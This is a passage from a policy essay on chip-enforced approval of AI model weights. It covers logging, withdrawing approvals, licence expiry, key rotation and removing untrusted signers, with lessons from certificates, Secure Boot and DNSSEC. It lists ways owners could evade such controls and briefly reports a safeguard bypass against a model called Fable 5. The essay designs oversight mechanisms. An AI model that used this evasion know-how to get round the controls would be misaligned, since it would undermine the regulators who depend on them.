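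Hashes would not fully hide which weights had been approved, because anyone with a leaked copy of the weights could compute its hash and look for it in the log. The authority could prevent this by hashing each approval together with a long random number, which the operator would pass to the chip. But the log would still reveal how many approvals there were and when they appeared, because each signed root in Laurie and colleagues' standard comes with the time and the number of entries. If a log that normally gained two entries a month gained fifteen in a week, a rival might guess that a major release or a military deployment was close.

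The authority could disguise the pattern of approvals by adding exactly ten entries every Monday and filling unused places with dummies. An insider might then pass off a false approval as a dummy. Inspectors from several approvers would need the random number for every entry to check what it contained. The public would have to trust the inspectors, at least until the authority published the random numbers, perhaps a year later. The authority could not alter the approvals by then, because they would have to match the old hashes.

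Website owners have wanted similar secrecy for the names of internal systems. An earlier draft of the second version of the IETF's *Certificate Transparency* standard included a way to remove parts of a name from a log entry. Benjamin and colleagues also allow an organisation to keep the log for its internal network private, which is reasonable because the organisation's own computers bear most of the risk. But a government that kept a private log for its military models would be asking rivals to accept approvals they could not see.

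Joint approval limits secrecy even without a log. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a government that wants to run a secret model must persuade at least two others to sign for it, and they will probably ask what it does. Governments are therefore likely to demand that their military chips be exempt from the scheme. Any exemption should cover a declared list of chips rather than create a special type of unlogged approval. With a special type, a thief could use a stolen key to sign unlogged approvals for any chip that accepted them.

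## Withdrawing approval from a model

An authority may need to withdraw an approval even if every signing key is safe. Its testers may have made a mistake, or researchers may discover a dangerous ability months after a model's release. The authority cannot cancel the signature, because the chip will keep finding it valid for as long as the chip holds the same public key. The authority therefore needs another way to make the chip refuse the weights.

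Website certificates, PC firmware and designs for AI chips offer four methods. Applying them to approvals of weights is an inference.

| Method | What the chip does | How an owner could try to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| List of revoked items | Checks the approval against a signed list that the authority publishes regularly | Keep supplying an old list |
| Online status check | Sends a query about the approval and waits for a signed answer | Cut the connection |
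| Deny list stored on the chip | Looks up the approval in the chip's permanent memory | Refuse the update that adds the new entry |
| Short lifetime with renewal | Checks that the approval has not run out | Set back the clock |

A revocation list works only if it reaches the chip, so an owner can keep running a withdrawn model by blocking updates. If each approval instead expires after a short time unless the chip receives a renewal, the owner gains nothing by blocking updates.

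A list of banned hashes would be easy to evade on its own, because an owner could change one weight. A chip that also requires an approval would reject the altered file. But if the chip checks only when it loads a model, a server that never restarts could run withdrawn weights for months. To prevent this, the chip would have to repeat the check while the model is running.

### Browsers that ignored failed checks

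For years, browsers checked online whether a certificate had been revoked, but they usually accepted the certificate if they couldn't complete the check. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by a Chrome engineer, explains why. Hotel networks often block outside connections until a guest logs in, but the login page may have a certificate that needs checking. A browser that required a completed check would have blocked that page, along with every site whose certificate authority had a broken status service.

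But an attacker who can intercept a visit to a website can usually block the status check too. The post compares such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome's developers therefore planned to drop the checks.

The alternative is to refuse the certificate when the status service doesn't answer. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) warns that attackers could then take down many websites at once by overloading one status service. Answers typically stay valid for several days, so an attacker can also defeat the check by saving a "good" answer from before the revocation and presenting it afterwards.

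The 2014 post makes an exception for signed programs. Someone who emails a malicious program usually doesn't control the recipient's network, so a check that sometimes fails is still useful. Such a check would also help an honest operator who unknowingly downloads a withdrawn model, but it would not stop an owner who wants to run the model, since the owner controls every cable to the chip. To stop that owner, the chip must refuse the weights when it gets no answer, and each query must include a fresh random number so that old answers do not work.

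Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority (CA) that issues free certificates, shut down its certificate status service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because the CA could see from each query which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The service also took a lot of resources to run. At its busiest, it handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second.

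Query volume would matter less for AI chips, since a million chips each sending one query an hour would produce about 280 queries a second. The privacy problem would remain, because the authority would learn which data centre was running which model and when. A company might accept this from its own regulator, but a government would probably not accept it from an authority that included its rivals.

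Browser makers now send out lists of revoked certificates in advance. Chrome's list contains about 35,000 revocations, around 1% of the total, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of all 4 million revoked certificates that appear in public logs and updates it every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kilobytes a day, while the certificate authorities' own lists total 300 megabytes.

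A list of withdrawn models could be small without special compression. Even if the authority withdrew all 30,300 approvals in the earlier one-year example, their hashes would take up less than a megabyte. Delivering the list would be harder. To stop Chrome from getting a new list, an attacker has to block its updates continuously from the moment of revocation. That is difficult for someone running a fake Wi-Fi network but easy for a data centre owner who never connects the chips to the internet.

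The authority could solve this by putting an expiry date on the list and making chips refuse all weights once their copy expired. An owner who blocked new lists would soon have no working models. Renewing this one small file would also keep all the remaining approvals valid, so the authority would not have to renew each one separately.

### Secure Boot's deny list

Secure Boot keeps its deny list in the firmware's memory. The list works without a network connection once installed, but it has run short of space. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a technical document about Linux boot loaders, says engineers blocked 150 files and three certificates after a flaw called BootHole was discovered in 2020. These entries took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available.

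A weight-signing chip with the same amount of memory could hold about 1,000 hashes. Suppose an authority has approved a model and 100 fine-tuned versions, each in six number formats. Withdrawing them all would add 606 hashes, or about 19 kilobytes, leaving too little room for a second withdrawal of the same size.

Engineers have dealt with the shortage on PCs by blocking old versions instead of individual files. Each program has a generation number, and the PC stores the lowest number it will accept. Every model approval could similarly include a family number shared by the original and all versions derived from it, so that one entry would withdraw them all. This would also block any version whose developer had removed the dangerous ability, and the authority would have to approve that version again under a new number.

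The deny list can also disable working machines. In 2023, attackers were using malware called BlackLotus to replace the Windows boot loader with an older version that had a known flaw. Microsoft could not list every vulnerable version because there were more than ten years' worth. From April 2024 it offered the option of adding the certificate that had signed all the older boot loaders to the deny list instead.

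Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) warns that some firmware fails to install the new Secure Boot entries and that certain VMware virtual machines will not start after the change. Microsoft says separately that PCs will no longer start from existing recovery drives, USB drives or network servers that lack the new boot loader. The owner cannot undo the change while Secure Boot is on, even by reformatting the disk.

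Microsoft therefore left the change off by default and promised at least six months' notice before enforcing it. In July 2026, more than three years after Microsoft's first fix, the security company ESET was still saying that the certificate would go on the deny list "soon". Microsoft had good reasons to wait, but PCs whose owners took no action remained exposed to the old boot loaders.

SecurityWeek reports that CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, advises administrators to install new trusted software and certificates before updating the deny list. Otherwise, their machines may reject the new software. Similarly, an authority withdrawing a widely used model should first approve a replacement and give operators time to install it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

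ESET also found 11 forgotten Microsoft-signed shims that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. An attacker could use a copy on almost any PC that trusted Microsoft's certificate for third-party software, even if the PC's owner had never used the product the shim came from. ESET reported the problem on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft blocked the shims on 9 June, 113 days later.

Some of these shims predate generation numbers, so they did not check them. The first chips to check approvals would need to ship with a working way to withdraw approval, since old firmware might not support a method added later.

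The certificate that had signed the shims expired on 27 June 2026, but this would not have blocked them because Secure Boot does not enforce expiry dates. A lifetime written into a model's approval would also have no effect unless the chip enforced it.

### Shorter lifetimes on the web

The web is now relying more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five CAs and all four browser makers supported the change, and five CAs abstained. According to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

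The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation alone is "untenable". The services that report a certificate's status can be slow or unavailable, and certificate authorities do not always revoke certificates when they should. The rules require revocation within 24 hours in some cases, but many organisations cannot replace their certificates that quickly. Expiry is more reliable because the browser enforces it without anyone having to act. Frequent renewal also gives organisations a reason to automate the work, which makes emergency replacement easier.

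The ballot still treats revocation as a useful addition, because 47 days is a long time to leave a dangerous certificate in use. Weight signing could also combine expiry with a revocation list. The list would stop a withdrawn model sooner on chips that received it, and expiry would eventually stop the model on the rest.

### Licences for chips without a network

A browser can usually rely on its computer's clock because the user wants the check to work, but an AI chip's owner may want it to fail and could set the clock back or cut its power. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes avoiding this problem by measuring use instead of time. Each licence allows one chip to run for a fixed number of clock cycles, the steps that pace a processor's work.

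1. The owner sends the chip's ID to the regulator, by email if the chip has no network connection.
2. The regulator signs a licence that contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of cycles.
3. The owner copies the licence to the chip, which checks the signature and both numbers. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the number and adds the allowance to its counter.
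5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. To withdraw permission, the regulator stops issuing licences. Petrie explains in a later paper on off-switches that this is better than sending a command to stop, because an "off" signal might not reach a shielded chip in an unknown location.

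A counter limits how much a chip can do after a withdrawal, but not when. An owner could save unused licences and run the chip much later. Petrie suggests that the regulator, before issuing more licences, ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier ones.

Petrie's later design makes saving licences harder. The chip first produces a random number, and the regulator signs a licence for that number only. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip is switched on, so the owner needs a new licence after every restart.

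The earlier design needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each weekly licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. The later design avoids this by using random numbers, but it needs far more signatures. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 checking circuits each and two licences a day per circuit. That comes to 2 billion a day, or about 23,000 a second.

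An authority could not issue so many licences with a key that it kept offline between signing sessions. It would need a separate renewal key that was always online, and chips should accept that key only for extending an existing approval. The key for approving new models could then stay offline.

Petrie's licences apply to a whole chip, so withholding one would stop every model on it. To withdraw approval from a single model, the issuer could include the latest list of withdrawn approvals with each licence, and the chip would have to install the list before adding to its allowance. Even a chip that had never been connected to a network would receive the list with its next licence.

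### How long a withdrawn model could keep running

The longest time that a dangerous model could run on chips that check approvals is

time to detect + time to decide + remaining lifetime.

Suppose a danger takes 49 days to detect, as long as the public took to notice the false Google certificate in the DigiNotar case, and the authority takes 2 more days to decide to withdraw approval. If it renewed the approval just before deciding, a 90-day approval would expire 141 days (49 + 2 + 90) after the danger arose. A 7-day approval would expire after 58 days.

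The table assumes that operators renew at the last moment and that expiry dates are spread evenly. On average, an approval would then have half its lifetime left when the authority decided to withdraw it. The last column shows how many approvals would expire if the renewal service failed for three days, about as long as a broken safe lock delayed IANA's ceremony in 2020.

| Lifetime | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Approvals that lapse in a 3-day failure |
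|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 416 days | 233.5 days | 0.8% |
| 90 days | 141 days | 96 days | 3.3% |
| 47 days | 98 days | 74.5 days | 6.4% |
| 30 days | 81 days | 66 days | 10% |
| 7 days | 58 days | 54.5 days | 43% |
| 1 day | 52 days | 51.5 days | 100% |

Shortening an approval's lifetime from 90 days to 7 reduces the longest exposure by 83 days. A further cut to 1 day removes only another 6 days, but a three-day renewal failure would then stop every model. Once the lifetime is about a week, faster detection helps more, since halving the detection time would reduce the exposure by 24.5 days.

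The decision can also take much longer than two days. If the authority took 113 days, as Microsoft did to respond to ESET's report, the longest exposure with a 7-day lifetime would be 169 days.

Operators can protect themselves against failures by renewing early. If they always renew when a third of the lifetime is left, a 90-day approval survives a failure of up to 30 days, and a 7-day approval survives one of a little over two days. However, early renewal also leaves more time on an approval when the authority withdraws it, on average two-thirds of the lifetime instead of half.

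To compare the two risks, suppose the authority withdraws one model a year and its renewal service fails for 10 days once every 20 years. If operators renew at the last moment, shortening the lifetime from 90 days to 7 cuts average exposure by 41.5 days a year. But a 10-day failure would then stop the average model for 6.5 days instead of 0.6, which adds about 0.3 days of downtime a year over 20 years.

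The shorter lifetime is therefore better unless one day with every model stopped is more than about 140 times as harmful as one day with the dangerous model running. These frequencies are invented, and the longer lifetime could easily be better. Stopping every model could affect thousands of hospitals and power companies at once, while many withdrawn models would have only minor faults.

The authority could set different approval lifetimes for different models. It could approve a new frontier model for seven days at first and extend this to 90 days or more as researchers gained experience with it. Small models in essential services could have a year. This is more practical if each approval has its own expiry date, because an expiry date on the shared list would affect every model at once.

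Attackers might also cause a failure deliberately. Petrie recommends that licences last at least several days, so that the authority has time to deliver new ones by satellite or on storage devices if the network goes down.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped the use of two leading AI models within days of their release. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of those safeguards and make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

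On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and contained no specific details of the danger. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

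The government partly relaxed the restrictions on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies then regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

Withdrawal was quick because customers used the models through online services and did not have copies of the weights, so the remaining lifetime in the exposure calculation was effectively zero. A weight check would have added little, and it could not have enforced the order as written because a chip cannot detect a user's nationality.

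The case also shows that the danger may lie outside the weights. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it responded with a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

If a chip had enforced approval of the model together with its safeguards, the authority could have withdrawn that approval and approved the same weights with the new classifier. The authority would have had to put the old approval's serial number on the deny list, because blocking the hash of the weights would also have blocked the repaired system.

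### Copies and users that remain

Open weights are much harder to withdraw. People who have downloaded a model keep their copies and can run them on older chips or on new ones that do not check approvals. They can also share the file or fine-tune it. Criminals may learn from a public withdrawal which model is worth finding.

Withdrawal could still make the model harder to use on a large scale. If most data centres had chips that checked approvals, companies could no longer legally or easily offer it to millions of people. But withdrawal would do little against a danger that required only one copy of the model, such as help with designing a weapon. An authority should therefore test open models more thoroughly before approving them, because it cannot count on correcting a mistake later.

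Some users may depend on a model whose approval the authority wants to withdraw. A hospital might use it to check prescriptions, or a utility to predict electricity demand. Switching could take weeks of testing, and an untested replacement might be more dangerous than the original. The authority could give these users temporary approvals limited to named chips, much as the US government restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations first.

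Such exceptions need an end date and conditions. For example, a hospital could keep a model for 60 days on chips with no public connection while it tests a replacement. Without a deadline, users have little reason to change. Even a planned change can be delayed. Google Trust Services postponed the end of its certificate status checks until May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

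### Grounds, notice and appeal

Before it approves any model, the authority should publish its grounds for withdrawing approval. These could include a serious error in testing, false information from the developer, a breach of the approval's conditions or a newly discovered danger. If the grounds are too vague, a government could use them to remove a model for political or commercial reasons.

Each withdrawal should also include a reason in a fixed form. Mozilla found that about half of all certificate revocations come without a reason and that CAs often use the standard reasons ambiguously. Browsers therefore cannot distinguish a stolen key from a routine replacement. A hospital needs to know whether a withdrawn model is dangerous in the way the hospital uses it or has only a minor fault.

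The Fable 5 case shows how hard it can be to agree on how dangerous a model is. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, but so could every model the company tested. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but its argument raises a fair question about whether withdrawing one model achieves much if others that remain available can do the same harm. The authority would have to withdraw those too or show that the model adds to the danger.

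Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common way to score techniques that bypass safeguards. The criteria are how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. An authority could use similar criteria to decide whether to withdraw a model's approval, though developers should not be the only ones to set the scores.

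The amount of notice given before a withdrawal should depend on urgency. For a minor fault, the authority could announce the withdrawal months ahead and let operators comment. For an immediate danger, it needs the power to suspend a model first and hear objections afterwards. The temporary suspension described earlier, in which two of five approvers can stop a model for two weeks, would suit such emergencies. If Fable 5 had been suspended this way on 12 June, the suspension would have lapsed on 26 June unless a third approver had confirmed it.

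The authority should give the developer the evidence at once, even in an emergency. The developer can rarely fix a problem without details, and it may know of an error in the evidence. Publishing the details could help attackers, so the authority might have to share them in confidence with the developer and an independent appeal panel. It could publish a summary immediately and the full reasons once the danger has passed.

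The rules would also need to set the model's status during an appeal. Restoring approval during every appeal would let a developer keep a dangerous model running by appealing, but never restoring it could let a mistaken withdrawal ruin a small company before the panel ruled. The authority could keep the most dangerous models suspended and renew approval for the others a week at a time until the decision.

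The method of withdrawing approval must let the authority restore it if an appeal succeeds. If the authority declined to renew a model's signature, it can easily reverse that decision by issuing a new one. A permanent entry on the chip may be impossible to remove, as with Secure Boot's deny list, so the authority should add one only after the appeal deadline has passed.

Outsiders also need to know the reasons for a withdrawal to judge whether it is honest. Bove reports that the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government cited national security for the June order too, and nothing in Bove's account shows that the order was retaliation. But suspicions of retaliation are hard to dispel when an order gives no details. Anthropic has since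 called for "a durable, transparent process" that applies equally to all leading developers.

An authority could avoid all these safeguards by letting an approval expire without comment. The law should therefore treat a refusal to renew as a withdrawal, with the same duty to give reasons and the same right of appeal. If the authority misses a renewal deadline without deciding, a short automatic extension would protect users from the delay. The authority would have to sign that extension in advance and leave it with an independent body, because the chip cannot distinguish a refusal to renew from an oversight.

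## Replacing a stolen key or removing a signing authority

If someone steals a signing key, the authority has to make chips reject that key and accept a different one. Withdrawing false approvals one at a time is not enough, because the thief can keep signing new ones. Replacing an issuing key is fairly simple, since the root key can certify a new one. Replacing a root key depends on what the designers built into the chip years earlier.

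Sometimes a signing authority still has its keys but can no longer be trusted with them. Removing it takes technical steps similar to those for replacing a stolen key, but someone else has to carry them out. Experience with both problems comes from PCs, the DNS and website certificates, so applying it to AI chips is an inference.

### Public keys fixed in silicon

A chip maker can store a public key in the pattern of the circuit or in fuses, tiny links that the factory burns to record ones and zeros. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse. Chip makers want this permanence because an owner who could change the key could install their own and approve anything. But it also stops the authority from replacing the public key after someone steals the matching private key.

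Keeping the key in firmware would make it easy to replace, but whoever signed the firmware could then decide who approves models. The chip would still need a permanent key to check the firmware. Designers have three main ways to prepare for a theft.

| Remedy | What happens after a theft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spare key slots | The chip switches to another built-in key | The factory fixes the number of spares |
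| Fuses that retire old keys | A signed order burns a fuse, and the chip never accepts that key again | The owner may not deliver the order |
| A successor named by the old key | The old key signs a statement that introduces a new one | A thief can sign such a statement too |

Spare key slots work well with fuses that retire old keys. NXP's i.MX processors, used in cars and industrial equipment, hold up to four root keys and have fuses to retire three of them. An AI chip could store the hashes of four keys in 128 bytes.

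Suppose the root key in use has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, and the spares are safe. If a chip has only one built-in key, there is a 40% chance that it will be stolen within ten years. If the chip has four keys, used in turn, the chance that all four will be stolen in that time is about 0.1%. The 5% figure is invented, and the results hold only if the authority keeps the private keys in different places and in different manufacturers' devices. The chip should also ignore each spare until the key before it has been retired, because otherwise a thief could target any of the four.

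The order to retire a key needs protection as well. If any root key could retire the others, someone who stole one could retire the rest and leave the chip with only the stolen key. An owner who wants to run falsely approved weights also will not deliver the order voluntarily, so the authority could include it in the chip's next licence, as it could with a list of withdrawn models.

If no other remedy works, owners have to replace their chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, including 1 to 4 years to change the designs. Burning a different key at the factory would not require a new design, so it should take less time, but a thief could still use the old chips for years.

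### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open standard for distributing software safely even after someone has stolen some of the signing keys. Sigstore uses it to distribute its own trusted keys. TUF divides the work among four roles.

| Role | What it signs | Equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and number of signatures required for every role | The list of keys that chips accept |
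| Targets | The hashes and sizes of files | Approvals |
| Snapshot | The current version of each list of files | The complete current set of approvals |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot | Evidence that the set is recent |

The timestamp key has to sign often, so it usually stays online. Someone who steals it can hide new updates from users for a while but can't approve a file. The root keys can stay offline because they sign only when the list of keys changes or is about to expire. The targets role can delegate to other keys and limit which files each may sign, which would suit a key meant only for minor fine-tuned versions.

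Suppose version 7 of the root list contains keys A to E and requires three signatures, and somebody steals key A. The authority replaces key A as follows.

1. The key holders write version 8, which contains B to F and also requires three signatures.
2. At least three keys from version 7 sign it.
3. At least three keys from version 8 sign it. B, C and D can meet both requirements.
4. The chip checks both sets of signatures, records the new version number and stops accepting A.

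The chip uses the old keys' signatures to check that the change is genuine. The new keys' signatures show that enough of the new keys work, so the authority does not hand control to keys that nobody can use. A chip switched off since version 7 has to install version 8 before version 9, because it needs the keys in each version to check the next. So the authority must keep every version available for as long as any chip might need it.

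The thief who stole A cannot change the root list with that key alone. But a thief with three of the original five keys could sign a different version 8, and any chip that accepted it would reject the real version 8. TUF cannot repair this by itself. Software users can reinstall the program with the correct keys, but a chip's owner may have no equivalent fix.

flexHEG could support a similar procedure, because Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the rules for accepting later updates. That flexibility would let the authority replace stolen keys, but it also means that one bad update could lock out the legitimate approvers permanently.

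### The Boot Guard keys that leaked in 2023

Intel Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a PC runs. The PC maker creates the signing key, and the factory burns a hash of the matching public key into fuses in Intel's chipset.

In spring 2023 a criminal group broke into the Taiwanese PC maker MSI and later published stolen files. Binarly reported in May that the files included Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products and firmware update signing keys for 57. It warned that the leak could affect other manufacturers' devices.

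Intel pointed out that the keys belonged to MSI, not Intel, but neither company could change the fuses in computers that customers already owned. Although MSI could use a new key for new products, those computers would accept firmware signed with the leaked key for as long as they were in use.

MSI told customers to download firmware only from its own website. This advice helps an honest owner, and an attacker would still need a way to write altered firmware into the machine. Neither protection helps much if the owner of an AI chip is the attacker, because the owner chooses the firmware and has physical access to the chip.

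### Microsoft's expiring Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011. Two expired in June 2026, and the third, which signs the Windows boot loader, expired on 19 October. Microsoft created replacements in 2023 and started offering the first of them to existing PCs in February 2024.

This replacement was possible because PCs store these keys in memory that an authorised update can change. But the PC's manufacturer first has to sign Microsoft's new key with its platform key, so for older PCs Microsoft needed signatures from many manufacturers. If a manufacturer has closed or lost its platform key, nobody can sign the update for its machines.

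Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, so a PC with only the 2011 certificates keeps working. However, it cannot accept deny-list updates signed with the new key or start a boot loader signed only with the new certificate, and its owner may not notice that it is out of date.

AI chips that enforced expiry would fail more visibly, because every chip that missed the replacement key would stop running models on the day the old key expired. An authority could reduce this risk by requiring each chip to confirm that it has the new key months before the old one expires, leaving time to find any chips that have not received it.

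### Two replacements of the DNS root key

The DNS root key has had two successors since 2010, and the process has been slow but mostly uneventful. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, can usually install the new key automatically. The root's operators use the old key to sign a list of keys that includes the new one. If a resolver keeps receiving validly signed lists that include the new key for 30 days, it adds the key to those it trusts.

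The 30-day wait protects against a thief who has the old key and tries to introduce a false successor. A resolver that receives a genuine list without the false key during that time restarts the wait. But the owner of an isolated AI chip could give it only the false list for a month, so a waiting period would be no substitute for requiring several signatures.

ICANN planned the first replacement of the root zone key for October 2017 but postponed it by a year. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) attributes the delay to confusing reports from resolvers. Some reports listed keys that had never existed, and others alternated between the old key and the new one. The delay gave engineers time to contact software developers who had forgotten to add the new key. ICANN changed the key in October 2018 and found only a few problems, none close to its threshold for going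 back to the old key.

For the second replacement, IANA published the new key in the DNS on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) calls the gap of nearly two years a standby period. For most of that period, many resolvers already trusted the new key, so IANA could have switched to it early in an emergency. An AI chip should likewise have its next root key before anything happens to the current one.

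Wessels and Arends report that after about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that send such data had the new key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the switch finished as planned, although some systems were affected. The old key was due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

One of the affected systems was a year-old ASUS router. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that the router's latest firmware, released less than six weeks before the switch, contained only the old key. The router rejected genuine DNS answers for the servers that held Reddit's images, so the site's main page loaded without them. Volunteers who maintain alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added the new key in February. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* also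 mentions an administrator's report that email had stopped working on servers with older versions of Ubuntu, a Linux system.

These were isolated failures, but a similar failure rate among AI chips could matter a lot. If 5% of a million chips missed a key replacement, 50,000 would stop accepting approvals. Devices can also keep old keys. About 3.5% of the resolvers in Wessels and Arends's data still had the 2010 key, which IANA revoked in 2019.

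### Eight guessable keys

In October 2026 browser makers had to quickly block issuing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, because the private keys could be worked out without stealing them. In the scheme eMudhra used, a private key is a number, and the public key is a fixed point on a curve added to itself that many times. The number normally has about 116 digits, according to The Indian Express' *‘Potentially catastrophic’* (2026). eMudhra's eight private keys were all smaller than 256, and one was 4. Anyone could compute the first 255 public keys and look for a match.

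eMudhra had created the keys at a ceremony on 30 April 2025. According to The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026), the company said that a step for encrypting and decrypting keys had produced a weak set alongside the intended strong one. The two sets had similar labels, and staff submitted the weak keys for certification (Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) gives this account).

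Test signatures from the new keys would not have revealed the mistake, since a weak key produces valid signatures. A weight-signing authority should check that the public key it certifies has the same fingerprint as the one the HSM reported, and test the key for obvious weaknesses.

A researcher reported the problem on the evening of 17 October. Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* gives the times of the blocks below. The revocation time is eMudhra's own figure, which Free Press Journal reported with the company's apology.

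| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's block reaches Firefox | Under 3 hours |
| eMudhra revokes the certificates | Within 14 hours |
| Apple and Android block them | 19 October |
| Microsoft blocks them | 20 October |

Mozilla and Google blocked the keys on the evening of the report, while Apple and Microsoft responded more slowly than eMudhra. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the keys themselves, so any other certificate for the same keys would fail too. Users did not have to update or restart Chrome. A list of withdrawn keys for AI chips should work the same way.

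Other software took longer to protect. Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026) reports that Mozilla also released new versions of Firefox for users whose settings kept them from receiving its block list. Developers of applications written in Go had to rebuild them with a patched version of the language. Browsers were also removing the root key that had certified the weak ones, and EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) gives eMudhra's initial estimate that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing as a result. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, links to reports that two Indian government websites would not load.

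Google found no website certificates from the weak keys in the public logs, and there is no confirmed case of misuse. But two of the eight keys were for signing software, and the logs do not cover software certificates. Microsoft, whose systems trusted those two, was also the last of the major companies to block them. Approvals of model weights are more like signed software than website certificates, which is another reason to log every approval.

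Blocking the keys left open whether eMudhra could be trusted with others. The company announced on 22 October that it would leave the global market for website certificates. But *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (Chrome Root Program, 2026) says eMudhra had not satisfactorily answered questions about how it handled keys. Chrome therefore decided to stop accepting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root too, although nobody had shown that root to be weak.

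### Certificate authorities that lost browsers' trust

Browser makers have also removed certificate authorities whose keys were apparently safe. The last column shows when Chrome stopped trusting certificates issued before the cut-off.

| Authority | Main faults | Faults became public | Cut-off for new certificates | End of trust in old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | Backdated certificates and a secret takeover | August 2016 | 21 October 2016 | September 2017 |
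| Symantec | Poor control over firms that checked applications | January 2017 | 1 December 2017 | October 2018 |
| Entrust | Repeated mistakes and slow revocation | March 2024 | 11 November 2024 | When each one expired |

WoSign, a Chinese company, issued a certificate for github.com to a customer who did not control the site. It also put false dates on certificates to evade a ban on an outdated hash function, and bought its competitor StartCom without telling browser makers. Mozilla and Google stopped accepting new certificates from both companies within about two months. Chrome then accepted their existing certificates only for the million most visited websites, later only for the top 500,000, and finally for none.

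Symantec was much bigger and, by Google's count, had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in early 2015. It had let outside firms check applications without supervising them properly, and Google said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of improper certificates at 127. Both sides had commercial interests, but the facts they agreed on were bad enough for browser makers to want Symantec's systems replaced. The process took 21 months, during which Symantec sold the business to another CA, DigiCert.

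Entrust's failures were less dramatic. In 2024 it disclosed more than 26,000 certificates that lacked required information, and it was slow to revoke them. Google concluded from this and earlier incidents that Entrust did not keep its promises to improve, and stopped trusting its new certificates without requiring proof that an attacker had benefited. Existing certificates remained trusted until they expired, at most 398 days after issue, which gave customers time to switch to another authority.

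Browser makers have also found a better way to enforce a cut-off. Mozilla and Google initially relied on the issue dates WoSign wrote in its certificates, even though WoSign had already falsified some. For Entrust and eMudhra, Chrome used the earliest time recorded by a public log, which the certificate authority cannot backdate on its own. A chip could similarly reject approvals logged after a particular entry.

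These terms would need to depend on what the weight-signing authority had done wrong. If it had been disorganised but its reviews were sound, its earlier approvals could stay valid until they expired. If it had taken bribes, every earlier approval would be suspect, and another body would have to review the most capable models immediately.

### If there is only one signer

Browser makers could remove these authorities because they controlled the lists of trusted roots and did not depend on any one authority for income. They were not fully independent, since Google and Microsoft also run certificate authorities. But several browser makers examined the same evidence in public, so one of them would have had difficulty inventing a case against a rival.

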